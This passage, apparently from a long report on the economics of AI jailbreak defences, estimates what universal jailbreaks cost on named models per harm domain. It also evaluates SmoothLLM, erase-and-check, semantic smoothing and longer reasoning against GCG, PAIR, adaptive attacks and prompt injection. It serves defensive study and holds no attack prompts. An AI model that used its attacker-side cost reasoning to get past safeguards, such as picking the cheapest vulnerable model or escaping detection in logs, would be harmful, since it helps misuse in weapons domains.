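The $58 and $278 quoted earlier for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are simple averages, the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost of a search that stops at the first:

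cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy

The price per attempt comes from the number of tokens used and the developer's published rates.

The number of attempts per candidate depends on how the attacker tests. A jailbreak that works a few times may not be reliable, and proving that it is takes many more attempts. Timm and colleagues calculate that 103 attempts are enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger. To save money, their attacker first tries each candidate eight times and continues only if at least four attempts succeed. If s is the share of candidates that pass this screen, the attacker makes an average of 8 + s × (103 − 8) attempts per candidate. With s at 10%, that is 17.5 attempts instead of 103.

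The average number of candidates an attacker needs per success is the total number of candidates divided by the number expected to pass both the screen and the full test. If 30 in 1,000 would pass, the attacker needs about 33. Timm and colleagues give less weight to borderline candidates and none to those that worked on half the requests or fewer.

The redundancy factor adjusts for successful jailbreaks that are variations on one idea. It equals 1 if the jailbreaks share no distinguishing techniques, and 10 if ten equally strong jailbreaks use exactly the same techniques. This adjustment is questionable because an attacker who draws candidates at random will find one of ten near-copies just as quickly as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks. Redundancy matters more after a jailbreak is found, because a developer can stop all ten near-copies by blocking the idea they share.

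With invented values of $0.10 per attempt, 17.5 attempts per candidate, 33.3 candidates and a redundancy factor of 1.5, the formula gives about $88. These were the actual estimates in July 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
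| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The dollar amounts depend on the attacker's method. Without the eight-attempt screen, the prices for Grok and Gemini would be roughly 5 to 11 times as high. With screens of one to 30 attempts, Gemini's median price ranges from $285 to $979. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried. Their automated graders missed about 24% of the answers that people judged successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2% of the others, so the true prices may be somewhat lower.

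### What "more than $14,200" means

The entries of more than $14,200 are cases where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 candidates of that kind would succeed. An attacker drawing from the same pool would then need more than 333 candidates on average, which they convert into a minimum cost.

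Finding a universal jailbreak in the pool should cost at least $14,200 on average, if the pool contains one. This bound doesn't cover attacks outside the pool, such as those that adjust to the target's responses, and these might be cheaper.

The bound also gives no way to rank the models that reach it. Grok's entry for biology is the same as Fable 5's for every domain, but the two models may differ greatly in strength. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the spread between models as more than a hundredfold. That figure compares an estimated price for the weakest model with a minimum price for the strongest, so the real ratio could be much larger for this pool of attacks. It could be smaller for an attacker who uses other methods.

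The 500 hand-picked combinations are better evidence than the random ones of how strong Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are. None produced a universal jailbreak on either model, though 385 (77%) were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search had found 63 (6%) and 18 (2%) among 1,000 combinations. On Grok and Gemini, an experienced attacker would therefore need only one or two candidates, where a random search needs dozens.

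### Labour and adaptive attacks

The dollar estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone without them would have to collect the techniques, write code to combine them and build a reliable way to grade the answers. If this took a skilled person three months and cost $50,000, the $102 for Grok would add very little to the first user's total. But the tools work on several models and domains, and if 500 people split the cost of building them, each would pay $100.

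Attackers who work by hand need time instead of tools. According to Davies, jailbreaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other kinds of harmful content. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $500 and $17 in labour. The $500 is about what the most expensive successful search on FAR.AI's leaderboard cost. A developer who makes jailbreaking take more time or skill can raise K considerably, even if the attacker's query costs hardly change.

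Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, could reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Nasr and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Ehghaghi and colleagues, used them to succeed more than 90% of the time against 12 recent defences whose developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A low success rate in a test with fixed attacks may therefore mean only that nobody has yet designed an attack on that defence. That design work is part of R, the development cost, which the attacker incurs once.

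Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because each needs its own search against the live model, which would have been too expensive across so many candidates and requests. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. An attacker, though, needs only one successful search, and researchers, including some at the UK AI Security Institute, have already automated the process. The prices for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are thus least informative about the attackers most likely to threaten those models.

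A long search leaves many suspicious queries in the developer's logs, which gives hosted services some protection that the 12 defences may have lacked. FAR.AI's formula has no term for losing an account partway through the search.

### Answers that are harmful but wrong

A jailbreak can make a model less accurate as well as less cautious. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) called this loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. The loss matters most to the non-expert described earlier, who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

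Cunningham and colleagues measured the effect with GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model's score fell from 74.2% without a jailbreak to 32.3% or 49%, depending on the jailbreak. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. An attacker whose jailbreak lowers the score to 32.3% has got past the safeguards but lost most of the expertise they wanted from the model.

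The cost per useful answer can therefore be much higher than the cost per answer. Suppose a project has five steps, and the attacker's chance of getting each one right equals the accuracy measured in that test. The attacker would get all five right about 22% of the time at the original accuracy, 2.8% at 49% accuracy, and 0.4% at 32.3% accuracy. Real projects allow for trial and error, and a multiple-choice score is only a rough guide to the quality of written instructions. Still, if the attacker has to test every answer in a laboratory, a mistake costs far more than a query.

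FAR.AI's prices don't include this tax. Timm and colleagues required answers to be detailed and relevant, and to contain at least half of the harmful points on a checklist, but they didn't test whether the answers were correct. They doubt that such a test would change the models' ranking.

Developers probably can't rely on the tax for much longer. Timm and colleagues cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues, in *Jailbroken frontier models retain their capabilities* (2026), that the loss of capability disappears as models become more capable. If so, the models that could give the most dangerous help will also lose the least capability when jailbroken. A defence that leaves attackers with only clumsy, heavily disguised prompts may have done more to keep them from getting useful answers in 2025 than it does now.

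### Going to the cheapest capable model

An attacker can switch models, so the price that matters is the lowest K among models good enough for the job. FAR.AI estimates that this was $102 for chemical weapons, $136 for radiological and nuclear, $164 for explosives and $206 for cyberattacks, all on Grok 4.5. For biological weapons it was more than $14,200, because random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

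If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times as expensive to jailbreak for help with explosives, an attacker who could get the same help from Grok 4.5 would still pay $164. Anthropic's extra spending would not change that price, however well its defence performed in tests.

Improving the weakest model can do more. The same hand-picked combinations that produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 produced none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Timm and colleagues found about as many as before or more. A developer can evidently block these jailbreaks in one domain between releases without fixing the rest, and when its model is the easiest one to jailbreak, everyone who might be harmed benefits.

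Switching models doesn't make every request easy, because a request that is hard to get answered on one model is usually hard on another. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts they took on each model, and the correlation between two models' rankings was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. But an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak on a weaker model avoids much of this difficulty.

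Attackers can spend even less by using open-weight models, which query-time defences can't protect. Davies reports that these models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write many of the harmful requests for their tests. They also had it answer the requests, and built their grading checklists from its answers. If a model like this can already give accurate help with a request, extra checks on a closed model don't change what an attacker has to spend to get that help.

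## Running altered copies of a prompt and taking a vote

Some jailbreaks stop working when a few of their characters change. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found this with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that uses a model's gradients to build a string of apparent nonsense and adds it to a harmful request. SmoothLLM, the defence they built on this finding, has four steps:

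1. The service makes N copies of the prompt.
2. It changes q% of the characters in each copy at random. It can swap scattered characters for others, insert new ones, or replace one continuous patch.
3. It runs the model on every copy, and a judge decides whether each answer amounts to a jailbreak. The judge can be a second model or just a list of phrases typical of refusals.
4. It takes a vote. If more than half the answers are jailbreaks, it returns one of those. Otherwise it returns one of the others.

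A tie goes to the defender, so two copies are already useful, because the jailbreak has to survive in both. These are the shares of harmful requests for which GCG worked with two copies and q at 10%:

| Model | Undefended | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

With swaps and more than six copies, the rate fell below 1% on both models.

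Running N copies takes N times the compute, not counting the judge. For the earlier service with 100 million queries a day, two copies would add $1 million a day and ten would add $9 million, compared with $237,000 for Sharma and colleagues' checkers. Under Gordon and Loeb's 37% bound, ten copies could be worth buying only if the developer expected to lose more than $8.9 billion a year without them.

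### How the vote changes the number of tries

Suppose a jailbreak has a chance a of surviving in any one altered copy, independently of the others. It wins the vote with probability

P = Σ C(N, t)·a^t·(1 − a)^(N − t), summed over every t greater than N/2

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. An attacker who keeps submitting the same prompt needs 1/P tries on average.

| Survival chance, a | P with 10 copies | P with 20 copies | Average tries, 10 copies | Average tries, 20 copies |
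|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64% | 0.056% | 157 | 1,775 |
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 1.7% | 21 | 58 |
| 0.4 | 17% | 13% | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 95% | 1.2 | 1.05 |

As N grows, the share of copies that comply gets closer to a, so extra copies help the defender when a is low and the attacker when a is well above one half.

Going from 10 copies to 20 raises the overhead from 900% to 1,900%, so the defence adds about 2.1 times as much compute. At a = 0.2, the attacker needs about eleven times as many tries, which makes the elasticity of attack cost about 3.2. At a = 0.4, the elasticity is only about 0.35. It falls below 1 when a exceeds roughly a third, so doubling the copies is worthwhile only against jailbreaks that most alterations break.

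SmoothLLM also draws new random changes every time a prompt arrives, so a blocked prompt may get through on the next try, which is not the case with the defences Lohn describes. At a cent per query, the 157 tries in the first row cost $1.57, and the 1,775 tries cost $17.75. The developer spends more on these tries than the attacker, since it runs ten or twenty copies each time.

A service could derive the random changes from the prompt itself, so that the same prompt always gets the same copies. The attacker would then have to vary the prompt slightly between tries, which takes almost no compute. A patient attacker's main risk is that someone notices 157 nearly identical harmful requests from one account.

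The table holds a fixed, but the attacker chooses the prompt. A prompt with a = 0.7 instead of 0.2 cuts the average number of tries from 157 to about one, and adding more copies cannot reverse that.

### What the certificates guarantee

Some of these defences come with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee against every attack that meets certain conditions. Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. The chance that one altered copy is safe is then the chance that at least k changes land in the string. If the defence changes M characters in a prompt of m characters, s of which belong to the attack string, exactly i of the changes land in the string with probability

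C(s, i)·C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M)

(*SmoothLLM* incorrectly lists the first term as C(M, i).) Summing this over every i from k upwards, and allowing for the small chance that a swap picks the original character again, gives the value of 1 − a to use in the vote.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it doesn't hold. Attack success fell exponentially as more characters changed, but never reached zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random swaps, their fitted curve was 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which stays above 1.3%. Their certificate therefore allows an attack to succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes.

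In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to block 95% of GCG-style attacks and accepts an ε of 5%, for which the fitted curve gives k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character attack string, and the defence changes 24 of the 240. They conclude that ten copies are typically enough. By their formula, though, at least six changes land in the attack string 98% of the time, so a single copy is safe at least 93% of the time, and two copies raise that to 99.5%. Running ten copies instead of two would take five times the compute and add at most half a percentage point.

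This certificate depends on constants fitted to a known attack, and it assumes the attacker doesn't adapt. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that a more robust attack would need a higher k. The result is more a forecast for attacks the developer has already measured than a guarantee against new ones.

A more general result comes from Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. To block a jailbreak with probability 1 − ε, they require each altered copy to produce a refusal with probability at least

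1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For 95% protection, the bound requires the model to refuse each altered copy with a probability of 89% if there are ten copies, or 77% if there are twenty. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial sum for ten copies gives a requirement of only about 70%. If the model complies with most altered copies, adding more can't produce a guarantee. Lin and colleagues also found in experiments that attack success changed more with q than with N.

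Researchers are still working on certificates. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) proposes one based on randomly removing parts of the input, and notes that a defence must leave the service's own instructions intact.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed erase-and-check, a defence whose certificate doesn't assume that jailbreaks are fragile. It deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens. A safety filter checks the full prompt and each shortened version, and the service blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defence catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the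 original request.

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, recognised 92% of plain harmful requests, and a small classifier they trained recognised all 120 in its test set. These rates are also the certified detection rates. With d at 20, about 97% of harmless prompts passed the Llama 2 filter and about 98% passed the classifier.

The cost depends on where the attacker may have put the extra tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens with d at 20, erase-and-check needs:

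- 21 checks if they are all at the end
- about 1,800 checks if they form one block anywhere in the prompt
- more than 10²⁰ checks if they can be scattered.

Even with the small classifier, checking a prompt for up to two scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds, compared with 4.59 seconds for up to four and 28.11 seconds for up to six. Adding a token takes the attacker almost no compute, so in this case the defender's compute grows much faster than the attacker's. In the version that needs the least compute, a guarantee for 20 tokens does not cover a 21-token string.

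Developers who don't need a certificate can check fewer versions. Kumar and colleagues detected over 90% of GCG attacks on their small classifier by checking a random 30% of the versions, which took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt. If detection had required deleting exactly the attack string, the rate would have been closer to 30%, so deleting part of the string must often have been enough.

### Comparing 256,000 queries with 20

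Robey and colleagues argue that with SmoothLLM "the bulk of the computational burden falls on the attacker". By default, GCG takes 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each, or 256,000 queries for one attack string. SmoothLLM typically uses at most 20 queries per prompt. Robey and colleagues describe the difference as five to six orders of magnitude.

The arithmetic doesn't support that. Dividing 256,000 by 20 gives 12,800, or about four orders of magnitude. The ratio reaches five orders of magnitude only with one or two copies, and it doesn't reach six even with one. Robey and colleagues also say that GCG takes several thousand times as long as SmoothLLM, but their timings, 90 minutes to two hours for GCG and 3.3 to 4.4 seconds for SmoothLLM, give a ratio between about 1,300 and 2,200.

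The comparison also sets the attacker's one-time search against computation that the developer must repeat for every harmless query. With ten copies, each prompt needs nine extra queries, so the extra queries equal the attack's total after about 28,000 prompts. The service in the example receives that many prompts in 25 seconds. In a day it would run 900 million extra queries, enough for about 3,500 GCG searches.

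Even a corrected ratio wouldn't show how much compute the defence adds to an attack, because GCG needs its 256,000 queries against a model with no defence. The relevant figure is how many more queries it needs against a model running SmoothLLM. Robey and colleagues have some evidence in their favour, since the strings they optimised with GCG against a version of SmoothLLM that allows gradients did no better than ordinary GCG strings.

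But the attacker can use prompt automatic iterative refinement (PAIR) instead of GCG. In PAIR, one model keeps rewriting a harmful request in ordinary language until another model complies. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports that PAIR takes 34 seconds on average and costs about three cents. The chapter's title gives the number of queries as twenty, which is also SmoothLLM's usual maximum for a single prompt.

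The developer also doesn't need a vote to stop GCG. A perplexity filter can block text to which a language model assigns a low probability, and it processes the prompt only once. In Robey and colleagues' comparison across four models, the filter cut GCG's average success rate from 23.75% to 0.5%, while SmoothLLM with ten copies cut it to 0.75%. SmoothLLM did better than the filter against PAIR, cutting the average success rate from 53% to 21%, while the filter cut it to 36%.

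### Jailbreaks that survive alteration

PAIR's prompts are fluent, so changing a few characters rarely changes what they mean. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller drop on Vicuna, from 84% to 66%.

Another of Robey and colleagues' experiments suggests that more copies wouldn't have helped much. They tried a stricter vote, in which the jailbreak apparently had to succeed in all ten copies. (The paper seems to state the rule backwards, since as written it would return the answer to the original prompt whenever the copies refused, but this reading fits the results.) For a jailbreak with a = 0.7, the stricter rule would cut its chance of success from 85% to 3%. But PAIR's success fell only from 47% to 43% on Vicuna and stayed at 25% on GPT-4, so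 the prompts that passed the ordinary vote must have worked in nearly every altered copy.

In the most recent test, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) ran 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, on six newer open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. None of the prompts had been adapted to any defence. On average they succeeded 13.3% of the time with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. The certificates didn't apply, because the harmful request was in the meaning of the whole prompt and there was no string to break or erase. In 1,800 runs of erase-and-check, the filter gave every shortened version of a prompt the same verdict.

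Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so only two had room to improve. With SmoothLLM, the jailbreak success rate on Granite 4.1 fell from 56% to 49%, which could easily be chance, and the rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues attribute that rise to the defence. In principle it could be, since random character changes can break a refusal as well as a jailbreak, which is how Best-of-N works. But a rise that large would appear by chance about 3% of the time, and they made 30 such comparisons. Erase-and-check, which can only block prompts, also appeared to raise the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 from 0% to 11%, so the measurements must be noisy. The study is better evidence that voting gives little protection against fluent jailbreaks than that it makes models weaker.

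When changing characters leaves a prompt's meaning intact, a defence can reword the whole prompt instead. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) have a model paraphrase, summarise, translate or otherwise reword each copy before the vote. A summary may leave out the fictional story that made a harmful request seem acceptable. The rewriting also takes compute. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, using the main model to produce ten rewrites, each about as long as the prompt, and ten answers would take about 23 times the undefended compute.

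Semantic smoothing did better than SmoothLLM against PAIR, but it protected much less when the attack could adapt. It let through 20% of ready-made prompts that had all worked on the undefended Vicuna. When PAIR ran directly against the defended model, it succeeded on 34% of requests, compared with 76% without the defence, so the defence stopped only a little over half of what would have worked. SmoothLLM with swaps let 48% through in the same test, and Lin and colleagues measured 60% in theirs. PAIR is a general-purpose attack, so the tailored methods that Nasr and colleagues used to break 12 other defences might do better. In Pratap and colleagues' test, attacks on semantic smoothing succeeded 16% of the time on average, slightly more often than with no defence.

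### Worse answers to harmless questions

The random changes damage harmless prompts too. Lin and colleagues measured how often each defended model followed the exact instructions in a prompt, such as writing only in lower case:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 38.1% | 19.8% | 19.3% | 35.4% |
| Llama 2 | 36.6% | 17.0% | 17.2% | 30.9% |
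| Qwen2.5 | 61.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% | 56.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.2% | 44.0% | 47.2% | 58.7% |

On three of the four models, SmoothLLM roughly halved the score. A developer would pay several times as much to give its customers noticeably worse answers. Changing fewer characters lowers the score less but lets more jailbreaks through. Even at q = 5% with 20 copies, Robey and colleagues saw Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fall from 76.7% to 70.3%.

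Part of this loss is avoidable. Lin and colleagues use the vote only to decide whether to answer, then run the model on the original prompt. This requires generating one more answer, but a harmless prompt that passes the vote gets the normal reply. They also repair each altered copy by rewording it before the model sees it. With this design, Qwen2.5 scored 58.0%, close to the 61.6% it scored without the defense.

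Ji and colleagues instead train a small network to choose how to rewrite each prompt. It learned to pick heavy rewrites, such as summaries, for prompts that look like attacks, and light ones, such as spelling corrections, for ordinary questions. The semantic smoothing scores in the table come from this version. Without the trained network, the score for Qwen2.5 was 42.5%. The light rewrites preserve quality, but the developer still has to run a full set of copies for harmless users.

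### Latency and cheaper versions

Whether users notice the extra work depends on the hardware. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a query took 0.7 seconds with one copy, 1.6 with two and 7.7 with ten, almost in proportion to the number of copies. In Robey and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, the time rose only from about 3.5 seconds with two copies to 4.2 with ten, probably because the chip processed the copies together. A service with idle chips could hide most of the delay. On a busy service, the extra copies would take capacity from other customers.

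Other recent measurements come from researchers proposing rival defences, who have a reason to make voting look slow. *SALLIE* (2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activations in a single pass. It reports 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for a text prompt, against a median of about 12.9 seconds for JailGuard, which generates eight answers per prompt. The timings come from different set-ups, so the ratio is only rough. *SecurityLingua* (2025) gives an average of 25 milliseconds for its own single-pass method and calls running 10 or 20 variations impractical for real services. In *Attention Slipping* (2025), SmoothLLM needed 20 times as many forward passes as the undefended model when tuned to match the attack success rate of the paper's own defence.

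The simplest way to save compute is to use fewer copies. With two copies and q at 5%, Lin and colleagues' defence cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 49.4% to 1% or less, nearly as low as with ten copies.

Hase and colleagues save compute by voting only on the start of the answer, because a model that begins by refusing usually continues to refuse. Their method adds random noise to the numerical form of the prompt, makes ten noisy versions, and takes a vote on each of the first 20 tokens. The PAIR attack's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 50%. The share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer was 60.5%, compared with 61.5% without the defense and 27.8% with SmoothLLM. The attack prompts were ready-made, so an attacker who adapted to the defense would probably do better.

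The compute saved depends on the length of the prompt, since the model still has to process all ten noisy versions. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the method takes about 7.8 times the undefended compute, not far below the ten times needed for full copies. With a 100-token prompt, it takes about three times the undefended compute.

A developer could save far more compute by running the copies only on prompts flagged as suspicious by a first test that uses little compute, an arrangement called a cascade. If 1% of traffic got ten copies, the overhead would fall from 900% to 9%, plus the compute for the first test. But that test has to detect the jailbreaks, and a perplexity filter flagged none of Pratap and colleagues' fluent prompts in 3,000 runs. A cascade using this filter would let fluent jailbreaks go straight to the model and send GCG strings to the vote, though the service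 could simply block those.

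## Letting the model reason longer, and why training changes the return

Voting multiplies compute and often makes ordinary answers worse. Longer reasoning also adds compute to every query, but it may give customers better answers. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its developer can make this reasoning longer or shorter without retraining the model.

### OpenAI's tests on o1

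Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack, using two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied the defender's compute by asking the models for more or less reasoning, and did no training against the attacks. How they varied the attacker's resources depended on the attack:

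- For an attack that fills the prompt with examples of bad behaviour, they varied the number of tokens.
- For an automated attacker, a smaller reasoning model that learned from descriptions of its failures, they varied the number of attempts, up to 25.
- For a gradient attack, they varied the number of optimisation steps.
- For malicious instructions planted in a web page, they varied the number of instructions.

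Most of the tasks had a clear rule, which left no doubt about whether an attack had worked. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything between two markers. The attacker controlled the text between the markers and tried to make the model answer 42 or give the correct answer plus one.

Zaremba and colleagues plot the results as heat maps, with reasoning compute on the horizontal axis, the attacker's resources on the vertical axis, and colour showing the share of the model's answers on which the attack succeeded. On the arithmetic tasks, attackers with more resources succeeded more often, but for any fixed amount of resources, success fell towards zero as reasoning increased. In some cases it rose first, as when the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, apparently because a model with very little reasoning couldn't follow the attacker's instructions.

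If both axes of such a map are logarithmic, the slope of a line joining points of equal success is the elasticity of attacker compute, meaning the percentage by which it must rise to offset a 1% rise in reasoning compute. But the charts don't show how many times larger one amount of reasoning compute is than another, so readers can't calculate the elasticity from them.

Forty people attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. Zaremba and colleagues then tried each prompt at the other levels.

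| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. With only 20 successes per level, each average could easily be off by a fifth, so levels 2 to 4 are indistinguishable. The elasticity of attempts with respect to compute was about 0.5 if level 5 used four times as much compute as level 1, and about 0.3 if it used ten times as much. It exceeded 1 only if level 5 used less than about twice as much.

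Longer reasoning raises the price of each attempt, k, as well as the number of attempts, n, because services that charge by the token usually bill for reasoning tokens too. Suppose level 5 used ten times the compute and reasoning made up most of the bill. An automated attacker would then pay about 20 times as much per success, for an elasticity of 1.3. Altered copies and checkers usually don't appear on a customer's bill, so they don't raise k. But a flat-rate subscription doesn't charge by the token, and a human attacker mainly spends time rather than money.

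An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this well on o1-mini but less well on o1-preview. A developer can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning. But at every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical ones. An input meant to prolong reasoning could therefore make the model easier to attack as well as increase the cost of running it.

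### Harmful requests without a clear rule

Extra reasoning did little to stop the automated attacker from getting help with something harmful. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It could usually find a version of the request that was close enough to the original to be useful and innocent enough for the model to answer.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading. The grader compared each answer with the original harmful request, but the model saw only the innocent version, and answering that may not have broken OpenAI's policies. They may well be right, but the developer still has a problem, because an attacker wants a useful answer whether or not it breaks a policy.

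Much jailbreaking involves requests where the right response depends on who is asking and why. A medical student and a poisoner can ask how a toxin affects the nerves in exactly the same words. Unlike an arithmetic problem, which has one right answer, their prompt doesn't contain everything the model needs to decide how to respond. More reasoning can help a model apply a rule reliably, but it can't supply a missing fact or settle a case that the rule leaves open.

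Longer reasoning helped against known jailbreaks. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 of them to 60 requests that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and scored the models on the worst tenth of their answers. The scores improved almost steadily as the models reasoned longer. These jailbreaks mostly disguise a request that remains harmful, so refusal is clearly the right response once a model identifies the request.

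A developer could also make the rule clearer. Zaremba and colleagues tested a set of OpenAI's content rules that they considered unambiguous, and attackers again did worse as the model reasoned longer. A ban on all help with a certain family of pathogens would leave a model less to interpret than a ban on help with "dangerous" biology. The broader ban would also block more legitimate researchers, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted with Fable 5's classifiers.

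### A defence that is partly free

The developer's defence bill, D, should include only compute that the developer would not otherwise buy. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, 1,500 reasoning tokens per query double the compute and add $1 million a day. If customers want that reasoning because it improves their answers, the developer would pay for it anyway, so any robustness that comes with it raises the attacker's cost without adding to D.

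Only the reasoning up to that point is free. Suppose answers stop improving at 1,500 tokens, but the developer continues to 6,000 for safety. The extra 4,500 tokens would cost $3 million a day, all of which counts toward D, while the checkers with a 23.7% overhead would cost $237,000. Many everyday questions need hardly any reasoning, so the free portion is small for them.

Many services let users choose how much a model reasons, so an attacker may also be able to choose the setting. More reasoning doesn't always mean more protection. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), an automated attack on GPT-5 succeeded on 14% of harmful requests with minimal reasoning, 23% with low reasoning and none with medium reasoning. No single elasticity fits these results, since the attacker's success rose and then fell to zero. Someone using this attack would choose the low setting, and the developer would gain nothing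 from the medium setting's protection, unless the answer the attacker wanted was too difficult for a model with so little reasoning.

### Reasoning that the attacker can see or direct

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting each model off at the limit or prompting it to continue if it stopped sooner. Reasoning for 16,000 tokens would add about $10.7 million a day to the cost of the example service, which is $1 million a day without reasoning.

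They first looked only at the final answers. In a test of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, resisted about 35% of attacks with the smallest reasoning budget and 75% with the largest. In a test where attackers tried to extract a secret from the model's instructions, its resistance rose from about 60% to 80%. The models' refusal rates for harmful requests hardly changed, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% at every budget.

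Wu and colleagues used fixed attacks, so these figures give only a rough elasticity. If every attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need an average of 1.5 attempts to hijack QwQ at its smallest reasoning budget and 4 at its largest. The model uses 160 times as many reasoning tokens and the attacker needs 2.6 times as many attempts, so the elasticity is about 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.14 for extracting secrets and roughly zero for harmful requests.

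The results reversed when Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the reasoning. A model may write something harmful while it works out that it should refuse. If each token has a chance p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of L tokens is harmful is

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at one in 10,000, that chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but the models' behavior matched this prediction. The share of harmful requests for which the reasoning stayed safe fell by 20% to 40% as the budget grew. For prompt injection, one 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 90% to below 20%, an elasticity of about −0.4 or lower, so extra compute made the attack easier. The prompt injection figure matters less in practice, because someone who plants instructions in a document usually wants to change what the model does, not what it considers. The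 drop for harmful requests matters more, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon can use them even if they appear only in the reasoning.

A developer can hide the reasoning, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually do, but Wu and colleagues give two reasons this may not be enough. First, attackers can sometimes extract it. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times in under 8,000 attempts. Second, some models use external tools while they reason, so a hijacked step can do damage before the model gives an answer. In a simulation of this, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget grew from 100 tokens to 8,000.

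### Evidence from newer models

Reasoning may change a model's decision less often than the reasoning text suggests. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of four open reasoning models at the first token of their reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would refuse with up to 88% accuracy, after adjusting for how common refusals were. They also kept the first fifth of the reasoning and sampled several endings, which nearly always led to the same decision.

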